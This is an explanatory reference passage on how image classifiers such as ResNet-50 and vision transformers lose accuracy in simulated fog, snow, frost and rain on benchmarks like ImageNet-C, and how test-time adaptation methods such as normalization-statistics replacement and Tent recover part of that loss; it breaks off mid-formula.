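# Image classifiers in fog, snow and rain, and how much accuracy test-time adaptation recovers

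## Image classifiers, weather and adaptation at test time

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "street sign" or "minivan". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, most of which were taken in clear conditions. In fog, snow, frost or rain they make more mistakes, often on pictures that a person would still recognise. Test-time adaptation is a family of methods for recovering part of the lost accuracy while the classifier is in use, by adjusting the trained network with the new, unlabelled images.

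### From a photograph to a label

Tests on large photographs usually use ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for validation.

A photograph of a road sign on a clear day enters the network as a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. The first layer, a convolution, slides 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. One filter may respond to vertical edges, such as the sign's pole, and another to patches of red. The map of one filter's responses is a feature channel. The filters move two pixels at a time, so the first layer outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 values.

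A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. The maps pass through 16 blocks of three convolutions each, becoming smaller and more numerous until the last blocks produce 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values. These late channels respond to larger and more abstract patterns, perhaps a flat panel on a post. Each block has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. He and colleagues found that shortcuts made very deep networks much easier to train.

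At the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels to one number and combines the averages into 1,000 scores, one per category. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. For the clear photograph, "street sign" might get a probability of 0.9.

Training sets the filters and the other parameters. The network assigns label probabilities to a group of photographs, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct labels, and an optimizer shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats hundreds of thousands of times. After training, the parameters stay fixed in ordinary use.

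### Normalization layers

In a ResNet, a normalization layer rescales the channels after each convolution. Much of the work on adaptation focuses on these layers, though they are a small part of the network.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed the original version to speed up training. A batch is a group of images that the network processes together. For each channel, the layer computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of all the channel's values in the batch, and then transforms every value x:

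x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ (a scale) and β (a shift) are parameters that the network learns for each channel in training. The mean and variance, together called the normalization statistics, are computed over every position in every image of the batch. With 32 images, a first-layer channel of 112 by 112 values gives about 400,000 numbers to average. A late channel of 7 by 7 gives 1,568, or only 49 with a single image, so the estimates for late channels depend heavily on how many images the batch holds and what they show.

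In use, the layer applies a fixed mean and variance, averaged from training. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed these values so that the output for an image would not depend on the other images in its batch. For a network trained on clear images, those averages come from clear-weather images only.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an edge-detecting channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, and the edge of the road sign produces a value of 4. Leaving γ and β aside, the layer passes on (4 − 2)/1 = 2, a strong response. Fog then flattens the contrast, so the channel's mean falls to 1.2, its standard deviation to 0.4, and the value at the sign's edge to 2. With the stored statistics, the layer passes on (2 − 2)/1 = 0, as though the edge were an average patch of the picture. With statistics from foggy images, it would pass on (2 − 1.2)/0.4 = 2,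 as before. Real fog also hides distant detail altogether, and rescaling can't bring that back. Still, Ioffe and Szegedy already planned to test whether their networks could carry over to new data "perhaps with just a recomputation of the population means and variances".

Other normalization layers do not use batch statistics. Wu and He (2018) showed in *Group Normalization* that one formula covers the whole family of normalization layers, and that the layers differ mainly in which values share a mean and variance.

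| Type | Values that share a mean and variance | Statistics in use | ResNet-50 error on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, across all images in the batch | Stored from training | 23.6% |
| Group normalization | A group of channels, within one image | From the image itself | 24.1% |
| Layer normalization | All channels, within one image | From the image itself | 25.3% |

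The errors are for training with 32 images per processor. When Wu and He cut that to two, the error with batch normalization rose to 34.7%, because two images give a poor estimate of the mean and variance. With group normalization it stayed at 24.1%.

Group and layer normalization compute their statistics separately for each image, so they store no clear-weather averages that could go out of date. Methods that adapt a network by replacing stored averages therefore don't work on vision transformers, a newer family of networks that process an image as a sequence of patches and use layer normalization. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, regard the failure of batch-normalization methods on transformers as structural and independent of the benchmark. Adaptation can still change the parameters γ and β, which batch, group and layer normalization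 all have.

### Distribution shift, corruption and severity

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is used on. Statisticians describe it with p(x), which is how common each kind of image x is, and p(y|x), the probability that an image x has the label y. Fog changes p(x) but not p(y|x), because a road sign in fog is still a road sign. This is called covariate shift, and Maharana and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on clear-weather driving and then used in fog or snow.

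The mix of categories can also change. Winter images may contain more snowploughs and fewer bicycles. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this label shift and note that it often occurs alongside covariate shift in real deployments. The combination complicates adaptation because a batch full of snowploughs has unusual channel averages even on a clear day.

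A corruption is a change to an image, such as fog or noise, that leaves its correct label the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They created ImageNet-C by applying 15 simulated corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strongest). CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness, and none of the 15 corruptions simulates rain. The other groups are noise, blur, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

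A program adds the weather to clear photographs, so every foggy image in these sets has a clear original with the same label. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on the 15 corruptions, because the tests are meant to measure how a model handles conditions that are new to it.

### Adapting a model in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model during use, with only unlabelled test images. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defined a strict form, "fully test-time adaptation", which uses the trained model and the new images but not the original training data. The paper excluded the training data for practical reasons, because a company may distribute a model without it to protect privacy, save bandwidth or preserve profit, and because reprocessing it during use may take too much computation. In place of labels, the method can use signals such as the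 normalization statistics of the new images or the confidence of the model's own predictions.

Developers have older ways to prepare a model for bad weather. They can add real or simulated pictures of fog and snow to the training set and leave the model fixed afterwards. How much this helps depends on how well they foresee the conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which further training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types. Developers can also retrain the model with labelled images from the new conditions, which give it the most reliable guidance. But collecting and labelling those images takes time, and the weather may change before they are ready.

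Domain adaptation and test-time training are closer to test-time adaptation. Domain adaptation trains the model on unlabelled images from the new conditions together with the original labelled data, before the model goes into use. Test-time training updates the model in use, but its developers must first build a second task into the original training, such as guessing how far an image has been rotated. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, describe test-time adaptation as a combination of domain adaptation and domain generalization, which is training meant to work in unseen conditions. In test-time adaptation, the model trains only on the original data, then adjusts to the new data.

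In the simplest experiments, a model adapts to one condition, such as fog at severity 5, then returns to its original parameters before adapting to the next. In continual adaptation, the model keeps its updates as conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced this setting with the example of a self-driving car, whose surroundings change with location, weather and time. At step t, the model must label new images immediately using parameters θₜ, then update to θₜ₊₁ for the images that follow. It cannot go back to earlier images, and it receives no signal when fog changes to snow.

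Maharana and colleagues identify two dangers in this arrangement. The first is forgetting. After many updates, the model may lose skills it had before deployment, including its accuracy on clean images. The second is the build-up of errors. The model learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones, and each bad update makes further wrong predictions more likely. In the worst case, the model collapses and gives nearly every image the same label. A reset removes both problems but also erases everything useful the model has learned since it started.

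### Measures of loss and recovery

Accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model's top label is correct, and error is 100% minus accuracy. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a summary measure, mean corruption error (mCE). Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s,c) is the model's error on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's, then

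CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the original tests. That does not mean that it mislabelled 76.7% of the images; it means that its errors were on average about three quarters the size of AlexNet's. The measure has a further drawback for anyone interested in weather, since fog, snow and frost make up only three of the 15 corruptions in the average.

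Plain error rates can also be hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues reported an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C for their method, Tent, with a ResNet-50, averaged over all five severities. Maharana and colleagues list 62.5% for the same method, network and test set, but only at severity 5 and in a continual test, where the model goes through the corruptions one after another without being reset.

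None of these numbers tells directly how much of the damage adaptation repairs. For that purpose the following sections use the recovered share:

recovered share = (adapted accuracy − unadapted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − unadapted accuracy)

The unadapted accuracy is the original model's accuracy on corrupted images, and the clean accuracy is the same model's accuracy on clean images. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of clean images correctly, 40% in fog, and 60% in fog after adaptation. Fog lowers accuracy by 40 points and adaptation raises it by 20, so the recovered share is 20/40, or one half. A share of zero means adaptation made no difference, and a negative share means it reduced accuracy further.

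The recovered share is a measure specific to this reference, not a standard one in the field. It becomes erratic when the weather lowers accuracy only slightly. If mild fog lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% and adaptation lowers it further to 77%, the share is minus one half, even though adaptation changed accuracy by only one percentage point. The share also excludes the effect of adaptation on clean images, which has to be measured separately.

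### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show when adaptation must help or must fail, if its assumptions hold. Niu and colleagues found that the theory so far offers results only for particular methods, signals and sequences of images, and no universal guarantee.

Controlled experiments with simulated weather use the same photographs with and without fog, so the fog alone explains the drop in accuracy, and the share that adaptation recovers is easy to compute. Variations with small or lopsided batches, long streams or a return to clean images test whether the gains hold in conditions closer to real use, but they are still simulations. Maharana and colleagues point out that the standard continual tests use a fixed list of corruptions in a fixed order, mostly at the highest severity, and never include objects from outside the model's categories. They advise against reading the scores as a forecast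 of performance in general.

Photographs of real weather best match the conditions classifiers face in practice, but they make it harder to tell what caused an error. A street in fog and the same street in sunshine usually differ in traffic, light and season too, so estimates from such pictures of the share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovers are at best approximate. Much of the real-weather evidence also comes from a related task, semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel instead of the picture as a whole. ACDC, a well-known set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, tests this task.

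## Accuracy lost in simulated fog, snow, frost and rain

Three short programs generate the fog, snow and frost in ImageNet-C. The accuracy figures can depend on the details of these programs, so a classifier that does well in this fog may do worse in fog from a different program.

### Making the weather images

Hendrycks and Dietterich generate fog with the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method for producing random clouds and landscapes. The algorithm starts with values at the four corners of a square, sets the centre to their average plus a random amount, and fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way. This gives four smaller squares, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on each with smaller random amounts until every pixel has a value. This produces a different patchy cloud for each image.

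The benchmark's public code scales the cloud values f to lie between 0 and 1. For a pixel of brightness x (0 for black, 1 for white) it then computes

foggy x = (x + c·f) · m / (m + c)

where m is the brightest value in the picture and c is the strength of the fog. The strength is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. In a photograph that contains some pure white, m is 1, so the contrast of the original shrinks to 1/(1 + c) of what it was: 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. A large part of the damage is therefore lost contrast, which normalization layers could in principle correct.

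The snow program scatters random specks, enlarges them and blurs them into slanting streaks. It then blends the photograph with a paler, greyer copy of itself, which makes up 20% of the blend at severity 1 and 45% at severity 5, and lays the streaks on top. The frost program adds a picture of ice crystals, as if the lens or a window had frozen over. At severity 1 it keeps the photograph at full brightness and adds the ice at 40%. At severity 5 it dims the photograph to 60% and adds the ice at 75%. Snow and frost completely hide parts of the object, and rescaling channels cannot restore those parts.

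The fog program takes no account of distance. In real fog, the light from an object weakens exponentially on its way to the camera: if half the light arrives from a sign 20 metres away, a quarter arrives from 40 metres and an eighth from 60. ImageNet-3DCC, a test set from 2022 modelled on ImageNet-C, follows this rule. Its fog program estimates the distance d at each pixel and computes

foggy x = x·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

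where A is the brightness of the fog and β its density. A sign in the foreground can then stay legible while the houses behind it disappear. The difference probably matters more for street scenes than for the many ImageNet photographs that show one object close up.

Brightness is in the weather group because it varies with daylight. It is by far the easiest of the four corruptions for classifiers, so including it raises the average accuracy for "weather". Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which degrades them slightly more.

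### What a severity level means

Each corruption has its own settings for the five severities, so fog at severity 3 need not be as strong as snow at severity 3. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each degradation by where it arises (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image-processing software, or the transfer of the file) and by its main visual effect. It treats weather, illumination and obstruction as separate effects. The ImageNet-C weather group combines these effects, since it contains fog in the air, ice on a lens and a change in daylight.

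Becker and colleagues also measured how much each severity level changes an image, using 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset for object detection. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. A lower ratio means a larger difference from the clean original, and a drop of 10 decibels means the average squared difference between pixels is ten times as large.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
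|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Snow | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Spatter (drops on the lens) | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |

The steps between severity levels are uneven. Snow changes a great deal between severities 1 and 2 and hardly at all between 2 and 3. Frost is slightly milder at severity 4 than at 3 by this measure and by a second one that compares image structure, but slightly stronger by a third, learned measure. Frost may come out milder on the first two because the code keeps the ice at 70% from severity 3 to 4 but reduces the photograph from 70% to 65%, which makes the whole picture a little darker and so closer to the original brightness. Even at severity 1, fog alters the pixels more than Gaussian noise does at severity 3.

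### Losses from AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich listed AlexNet's error on each corruption, so readers can convert their corruption errors to ordinary error rates. AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of the clean images and ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9%. The table averages over all five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 corruption error (AlexNet = 100) | ResNet-50 error | Accuracy lost by ResNet-50 | Accuracy lost by AlexNet |
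|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 78 | 68% | 44 points | 43 points |
| Frost | 75 | 62% | 38 points | 39 points |
| Fog | 66 | 54% | 30 points | 38 points |
| Brightness | 57 | 32% | 8 points | 13 points |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in every row, but in snow and frost it loses as much accuracy as AlexNet does, so it is ahead there only because it is more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same across the 15 corruptions. On a relative version of mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105 and AlexNet 100. They concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". Fog is a partial exception, since ResNet-50 lost about a fifth less accuracy in it than AlexNet did.

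Some larger designs did better, including ResNeXt-101, a wider and deeper variant of ResNet-50, which had a relative score of 80. When Hendrycks and Dietterich evened out the local contrast of each image and briefly retrained ResNet-50 on such images, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. A standard noise-removal filter instead raised the mCE to 82.1, apparently because it also erased fine detail from images without noise.

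They also tested stability, using sequences of more than 30 frames in which the snow changes slightly from one frame to the next. Based on their figures, ResNet-50 changed its label between neighbouring frames about 7.5% of the time, or roughly twice per sequence, and AlexNet 12% of the time. A classifier on a moving car would have this problem even where its average accuracy looked acceptable.

### Accuracy at severity 5

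Most work on adaptation uses only the highest severity, where the losses are larger. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of three unadapted models on each corruption. The models are two versions of ResNet-50 and one mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-Base.

| Corruption, severity 5 | ResNet-50, batch normalization | ResNet-50, group normalization | ViT-Base, layer normalization |
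|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 16.8% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Frost | 23.4% | 47.4% | 26.3% |
| Fog | 24.6% | 33.6% | 47.4% |
| Brightness | 59.0% | 69.2% | 54.7% |
| Average of snow, frost and fog | 21.6% | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all four | 31.0% | 47.7% | 36.1% |

If the first model has the usual clean accuracy for a ResNet-50, about 76%, it loses 51 or 52 points in fog at this severity and 59 in snow. The recovered share is the accuracy regained divided by these losses. Including brightness raises the model's weather average from 21.6% to 31.0%.

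Models lose much less accuracy at lower severities. Over all 15 corruptions, Niu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 18.0% for the batch-normalized ResNet-50 at severity 5 and 39.7% at severity 3. The other two models averaged about 30% at severity 5 and 54% at severity 3.

Weather is also far from the hardest group of corruptions for this ResNet-50, which labelled only 2.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise. At severity 5, noise and fog are about equally far from the clean original in decibels, yet the network is about eleven times as accurate in fog. How much the pixels change is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a network will make, and Becker and colleagues warn against using their measures for that purpose.

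The group-normalized ResNet-50 is more than twice as accurate in snow and frost as the batch-normalized one, but the table doesn't show how much of that gap is due to normalization. Normalization could contribute, because the group-normalized model stores no clear-weather averages, which may not suit snow or frost. But the two models came from public libraries and also differ in training recipe. The group-normalized model is ten points ahead even in brightness, whereas Wu and He found the two kinds of normalization within half a point of each other on clean images under the same training.

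Hendrycks and Dietterich tested VGG-19, an older network, with and without batch normalization. The version with batch normalization had a lower corruption error in snow (80 against 89), frost (78 against 86) and fog (69 against 75), and lost less accuracy relative to its clean score. So batch normalization does not in itself make a fixed network fragile in bad weather.

The second result, from *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025), is for another batch-normalized ResNet-50, tested on small samples of 512 severity 5 images. Without adaptation, it scored 24% in snow, 33% in frost and 30% in fog, about five to ten points above the model in the table. Under Gaussian noise it scored 21%, almost ten times the table model's score. The two models share an architecture and normalization method, so the gap is most likely due to differences in training. Comparing adaptation methods across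 papers can be very misleading if the starting models differ this much.

### Newer and larger models

Murphy and colleagues mainly tested vision transformers, in three sizes, on ImageNet-C, apparently also at severity 5. Their results without adaptation show how much a stronger starting model reduces the loss of accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
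| ViT-S | 22 million | 43.6% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 70.4% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 62.2% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 77.9% |
| ViT-L | 307 million | 66.3% | 62.3% | 62.6% | 80.2% |

ViT-Base is about 19 points more accurate than ViT-S in each of snow, frost and fog. ViT-L, the largest of these models, is four points more accurate than ViT-Base in snow, no more accurate in frost, and three points less accurate in fog. It still mislabels more than a third of the frosted and foggy images, compared with a fifth of the brightened ones.

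The ViT-Base figures differ sharply from those of Niu and colleagues. A model of the same name and size scores 62.2% in snow in one paper and 15.8% in the other. Differences in training data, training recipe and image scaling before input could each contribute, but the published tables do not show how much each matters. Vision transformers therefore have no typical accuracy in snow. The share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovers is meaningful only alongside the particular model's unadapted accuracy, since a method that adds 30 points to the weaker ViT-Base could not add as much to the stronger one.

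Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, compared two models of the ViT-Base size on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to very small pictures in 100 categories. One had learned the 100 categories from labelled pictures. The other was CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and classifies by comparing a picture with the name of each category. At severity 5 the unadapted results were:

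| Model | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 79.7% | 57.1% | about 86% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.4% | 49.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% |

CLIP is less accurate throughout, partly because it had no training on these categories. With brightness as a rough stand-in for clear conditions, fog lowers accuracy by 29 points for the supervised model and 15 for CLIP, while snow lowers it by about 6 points for the supervised model and 9 for CLIP. Training on captions therefore does not make a model more robust to weather in general. Sabour and colleagues also found that, in layer after layer, the features of corrupted images move further from those of clean images as severity rises. An adaptation method can measure this shift without labels.

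### Why weather looks milder on CIFAR-10-C

Reported error rates in snow, frost and fog are much lower on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* reported that an unadapted network mislabelled 25.1% of CIFAR-10-C images in snow, 41.3% in frost and 26.0% in fog at severity 5, compared with 72.3% under Gaussian noise. On ImageNet-C, the batch-normalized ResNet-50 of Niu and colleagues mislabelled more than 75% of the images in each of the three kinds of weather.

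Part of the reason is that ImageNet's categories are harder to tell apart than CIFAR-10's. A vague outline is often enough to choose among CIFAR-10's broad categories, such as "ship" and "horse". ImageNet includes many dog breeds that differ in small details of coat and face, and fog and frost obscure fine detail first.

The other part is that the public code uses weaker settings for the small pictures.

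| Setting | ImageNet-C, severity 1 | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog strength c | 1.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Contrast left in fog (if m = 1) | 40% | 25% | 83% | 40% |
| Frost: weight of photograph and ice | 1 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.75 and 0.45 |
| Snow: share of the paler copy | 20% | 45% | 5% | 20% |

The thickest fog in CIFAR-10-C is only as strong as the thinnest fog in ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C's heaviest snow whitens images only as much as ImageNet-C's lightest. A result at severity 5 on one set is therefore a poor guide to results at severity 5 on the other. Some conditions are still hard at the weaker CIFAR settings, as the supervised transformer's 57.1% in CIFAR-100-C fog shows.

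### Rain

The closest corruption to rain in ImageNet-C is spatter, which imitates drops of rain or mud on the lens. It is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main test. AlexNet mislabelled 71.8% of the spattered images on average, ten percentage points fewer than in fog, and the effect of spatter at severity 1 is barely measurable.

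*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes two ways to simulate the parts of a rainy scene other than drops on the lens. Physics-based rendering, also the subject of *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), calculates how drops fall and how they affect the light that reaches the camera. It needs no training images, and the user can set the amount of rain. A neural network trained to turn clear pictures into rainy ones can reproduce wet surfaces, heavy cloud and gloom, but gives the user less control. The 2020 paper combines the two methods, using the network for the gloom and the physical model for the falling drops.

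In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested traffic-sign classifiers in simulated rain, snow, haze and nine other conditions, each at five levels. They added the conditions to videos of Belgian streets with visual-effects software and cropped out signs of 14 types. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear images and tested them on 3,334 images for every condition and level. One was a small network with two convolutional layers, and the others were older methods.

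In rain, the convolutional network's accuracy fell more from clear images to level 1 than between any two later levels, because even light rain filled the scene with particles that covered parts of the signs. In snow, classifiers whose accuracy differed at lower levels performed similarly at the highest. Haze reduced the convolutional network's accuracy comparatively little. Temel and colleagues found that blur, overexposure and video-coding errors reduced accuracy more than weather did, since they destroy or displace the shapes on the sign. This ranking may not hold for dogs or birds, because signs have bold outlines and few colours, and it may not hold for much larger networks.

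The simulated snow images also leave out wipers and the snow that collects on glass, because the software imitated a camera with no windshield in front of it (*Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, 2019).

Training on simulated conditions helped somewhat. When Temel and colleagues added training images from a video-game engine that showed conditions such as snow and rain, the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 4.3% in snow and 0.7% in rain. It also rose by 3.5% in haze, although the added images contained no haze. They suggest that blur and overexposure, which the added images did include, resemble haze closely enough to prepare a classifier for it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used the same signs to test whether training in light weather improves accuracy in heavy weather. He trained a second network to imitate a change in conditions,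 such as the onset of snow, and used it to generate difficult examples for the classifier. After training with low levels of snow and similar conditions, his classifiers were up to 15 points more accurate in harsher conditions than the best alternatives he tried.

A car must also find a sign before it can read it. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) tested two detection programs on whole street scenes. On average, severe conditions lowered precision (the share of reported signs that were real) by 29% and recall (the share of real signs that the programs found) by 68%. These averages cover dirty lenses and blur as well as rain, snow and haze. Even so, the larger drop in recall suggests that a classifier's accuracy on cropped signs overstates how well a complete system would do, because most failures are signs the system never finds.

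### Comparison with people

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, and they called the supposedly "superhuman" classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman". They did not test people on ImageNet-C, and the experiments they cite used other kinds of damage. Dodge and Karam found that people recognised noisy and blurred images better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on noise or blur. Geirhos and colleagues, who used noise and elastic distortion, found that people and networks also make different mistakes. It is reasonable to expect people to do better in fog and snow too, but these experiments do not measure how much better.

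Each ImageNet-C image keeps the label of its clear original, so a classifier gets no credit for a sensible guess when thick frost completely covers the object. Some severity 5 images may show too little of the object for anyone to recognise it. The share of lost accuracy that adaptation recovers is calculated with accuracy on clean images as the upper limit, but the real limit is probably lower, especially in snow and frost, which hide parts of the picture.

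## How test-time adaptation works and what it can restore in theory

Fog, snow and frost degrade images in different ways, and only some of the damage is reversible. The physics of fog gives a first indication of how much of it an adapting model could undo.

### What fog does to light

Fog droplets scatter away part of the light from an object and scatter daylight towards the camera in its place. The standard model, which the fog program of ImageNet-3DCC follows, is

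observed light = t × scene + (1 − t) × airlight

The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the airlight is the brightness of the fog itself. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this model to add fog to clear street scenes. Newer simulators, such as the one in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), still use it.

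If t is 0.25 and the airlight is 1 (pure white), a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, and a lighter pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.90. The difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Subtracting the mean of the two pixels and dividing by their standard deviation cancels out the fog without using the values of t or the airlight. In the clear picture the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the pixels become −1 and +1. In the foggy picture the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the pixels again become −1 and +1.

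The same cancellation applies in a network, although it normalizes feature channels instead of pixels. Because a convolution computes weighted sums of pixels, fog that multiplies every pixel by t and adds a constant also multiplies each first-layer channel by t and adds a constant. If the fog is equally thick across all images in a batch, a first normalization layer that uses the batch's own mean and variance removes it almost exactly, so later layers receive nearly the same values as in clear weather.

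Camera noise limits this. Becker and colleagues' taxonomy places fog in the environment and noise in the sensor, so the fog weakens the light before the sensor adds noise at full strength. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the two pixels is 40 times the noise in the clear picture but only 10 times in the foggy one. Stretching the contrast back to its original range makes the noise four times as large. In *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking*, Lee, Hirakawa and Nguyen (2016) give the general rule that reversing the fog divides the noise variance by t². They also point out that fog is bright, and that bright areas have more random noise because light arrives in discrete photons.

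Sakaridis and colleagues define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05. Restoring the contrast of an object at that distance would multiply the noise by 20.

The fog in ImageNet-C largely avoids this problem because the program adds it to finished photographs, which weakens their camera noise along with the scene. The program still loses some precision when it saves the picture with 256 brightness levels, since the two pixels are about 100 levels apart in the clear picture and 25 in the foggy one. At severity 5, this fog leaves about 25% of the contrast, as in the example, but it is probably easier to correct than real fog of the same strength because the noise is weaker.

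Real fog also obscures distant objects more than near ones. Fog with a visibility of about 86 metres lets through half the light from a sign 20 metres away and a quarter of the light from a house 40 metres away. A light patch on the sign with a brightness of 0.6 reaches the camera as 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. A dark patch on the house with a brightness of 0.2 reaches it as 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, which is also 0.80. Normalization with one mean and one standard deviation gives equal inputs equal outputs, so it cannot restore one patch to 0.6 and the other to 0.2. In an edge-detecting channel, the sign's edges keep half their strength and the house's edges keep a quarter, so a single rescaling leaves the near edges too strong or the far edges too weak. A full correction would need a separate t for every pixel, which would require estimating the distance at each one.

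A snowflake in front of an object is a more extreme case, because t is effectively zero at that pixel and the camera records the flake whatever lies behind it. Scenes with values of 0.2 and 0.6 at that spot produce identical pictures, so no calculation on the picture can determine which value was there.

### The information limit

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, covers all of these cases. It states that a processed version of a picture can never carry more information about the label than the picture itself does. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching statement about accuracy for two categories: the best possible classifier for processed pictures makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the originals. This is because processing a picture and then classifying the result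 is itself one way of classifying the original, so the best classifier for the originals must do at least as well.

Adaptation can still help, because a network trained on clear pictures is far from the best possible classifier for foggy ones. Turgeman and Tirer note that processing that brings new images closer to the training images is "trivially expected" to help a fixed classifier under a distribution shift. Adaptation can therefore recover information that is still in the picture but that the unadapted model misreads. Other images taken in the same weather can also help, because they show how thick the fog is, but they don't show what a snowflake hides in a particular picture.

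An older experiment gives a rough idea of how the two kinds of loss compare. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested photographs in 257 categories with simulated haze that thickened with distance. At the strongest level, the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on clear pictures fell from 71.7% to 21.7%. The best of eight haze-removal programs raised it to 42.5%, recovering 42% of the loss. Training on labelled pictures with the same haze, without haze removal, raised it to 51.9%, recovering 60%. The remaining 20 points are not all due to lost information, because the network had at most 60 training pictures per category.

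### Seven methods

Seven methods illustrate the main ways to recover the remaining information. They differ in what they change and how many test images they need.

| Method | What it changes | Test images it needs | Gradient steps on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics replacement | Means and variances in batch normalization | A batch, or one image if mixed with stored values | None |
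| Tent | The same statistics, and the scale γ and shift β | A batch | One per batch |
| Entropy filtering | Usually γ and β | A batch | One per batch, using only some images |
| Test-time training | Layers shared with a side task | One or more | One or more |
| MEMO | All parameters, for a single image | One | One per image |
| DDA | The image | One | None |
| NEO | The features just before the final scores | One or more | None |

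### Replacing the normalization statistics

The simplest method replaces the stored clear-weather mean and variance in each batch normalization layer with values from the test images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, proposed a version that also works with few images. For n test images with mean μₜ and variance σₜ², and stored training values μₛ and σₛ², the layer uses

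μ = [N / (N + n)] μₛ + [n / (N + n)] μₜ

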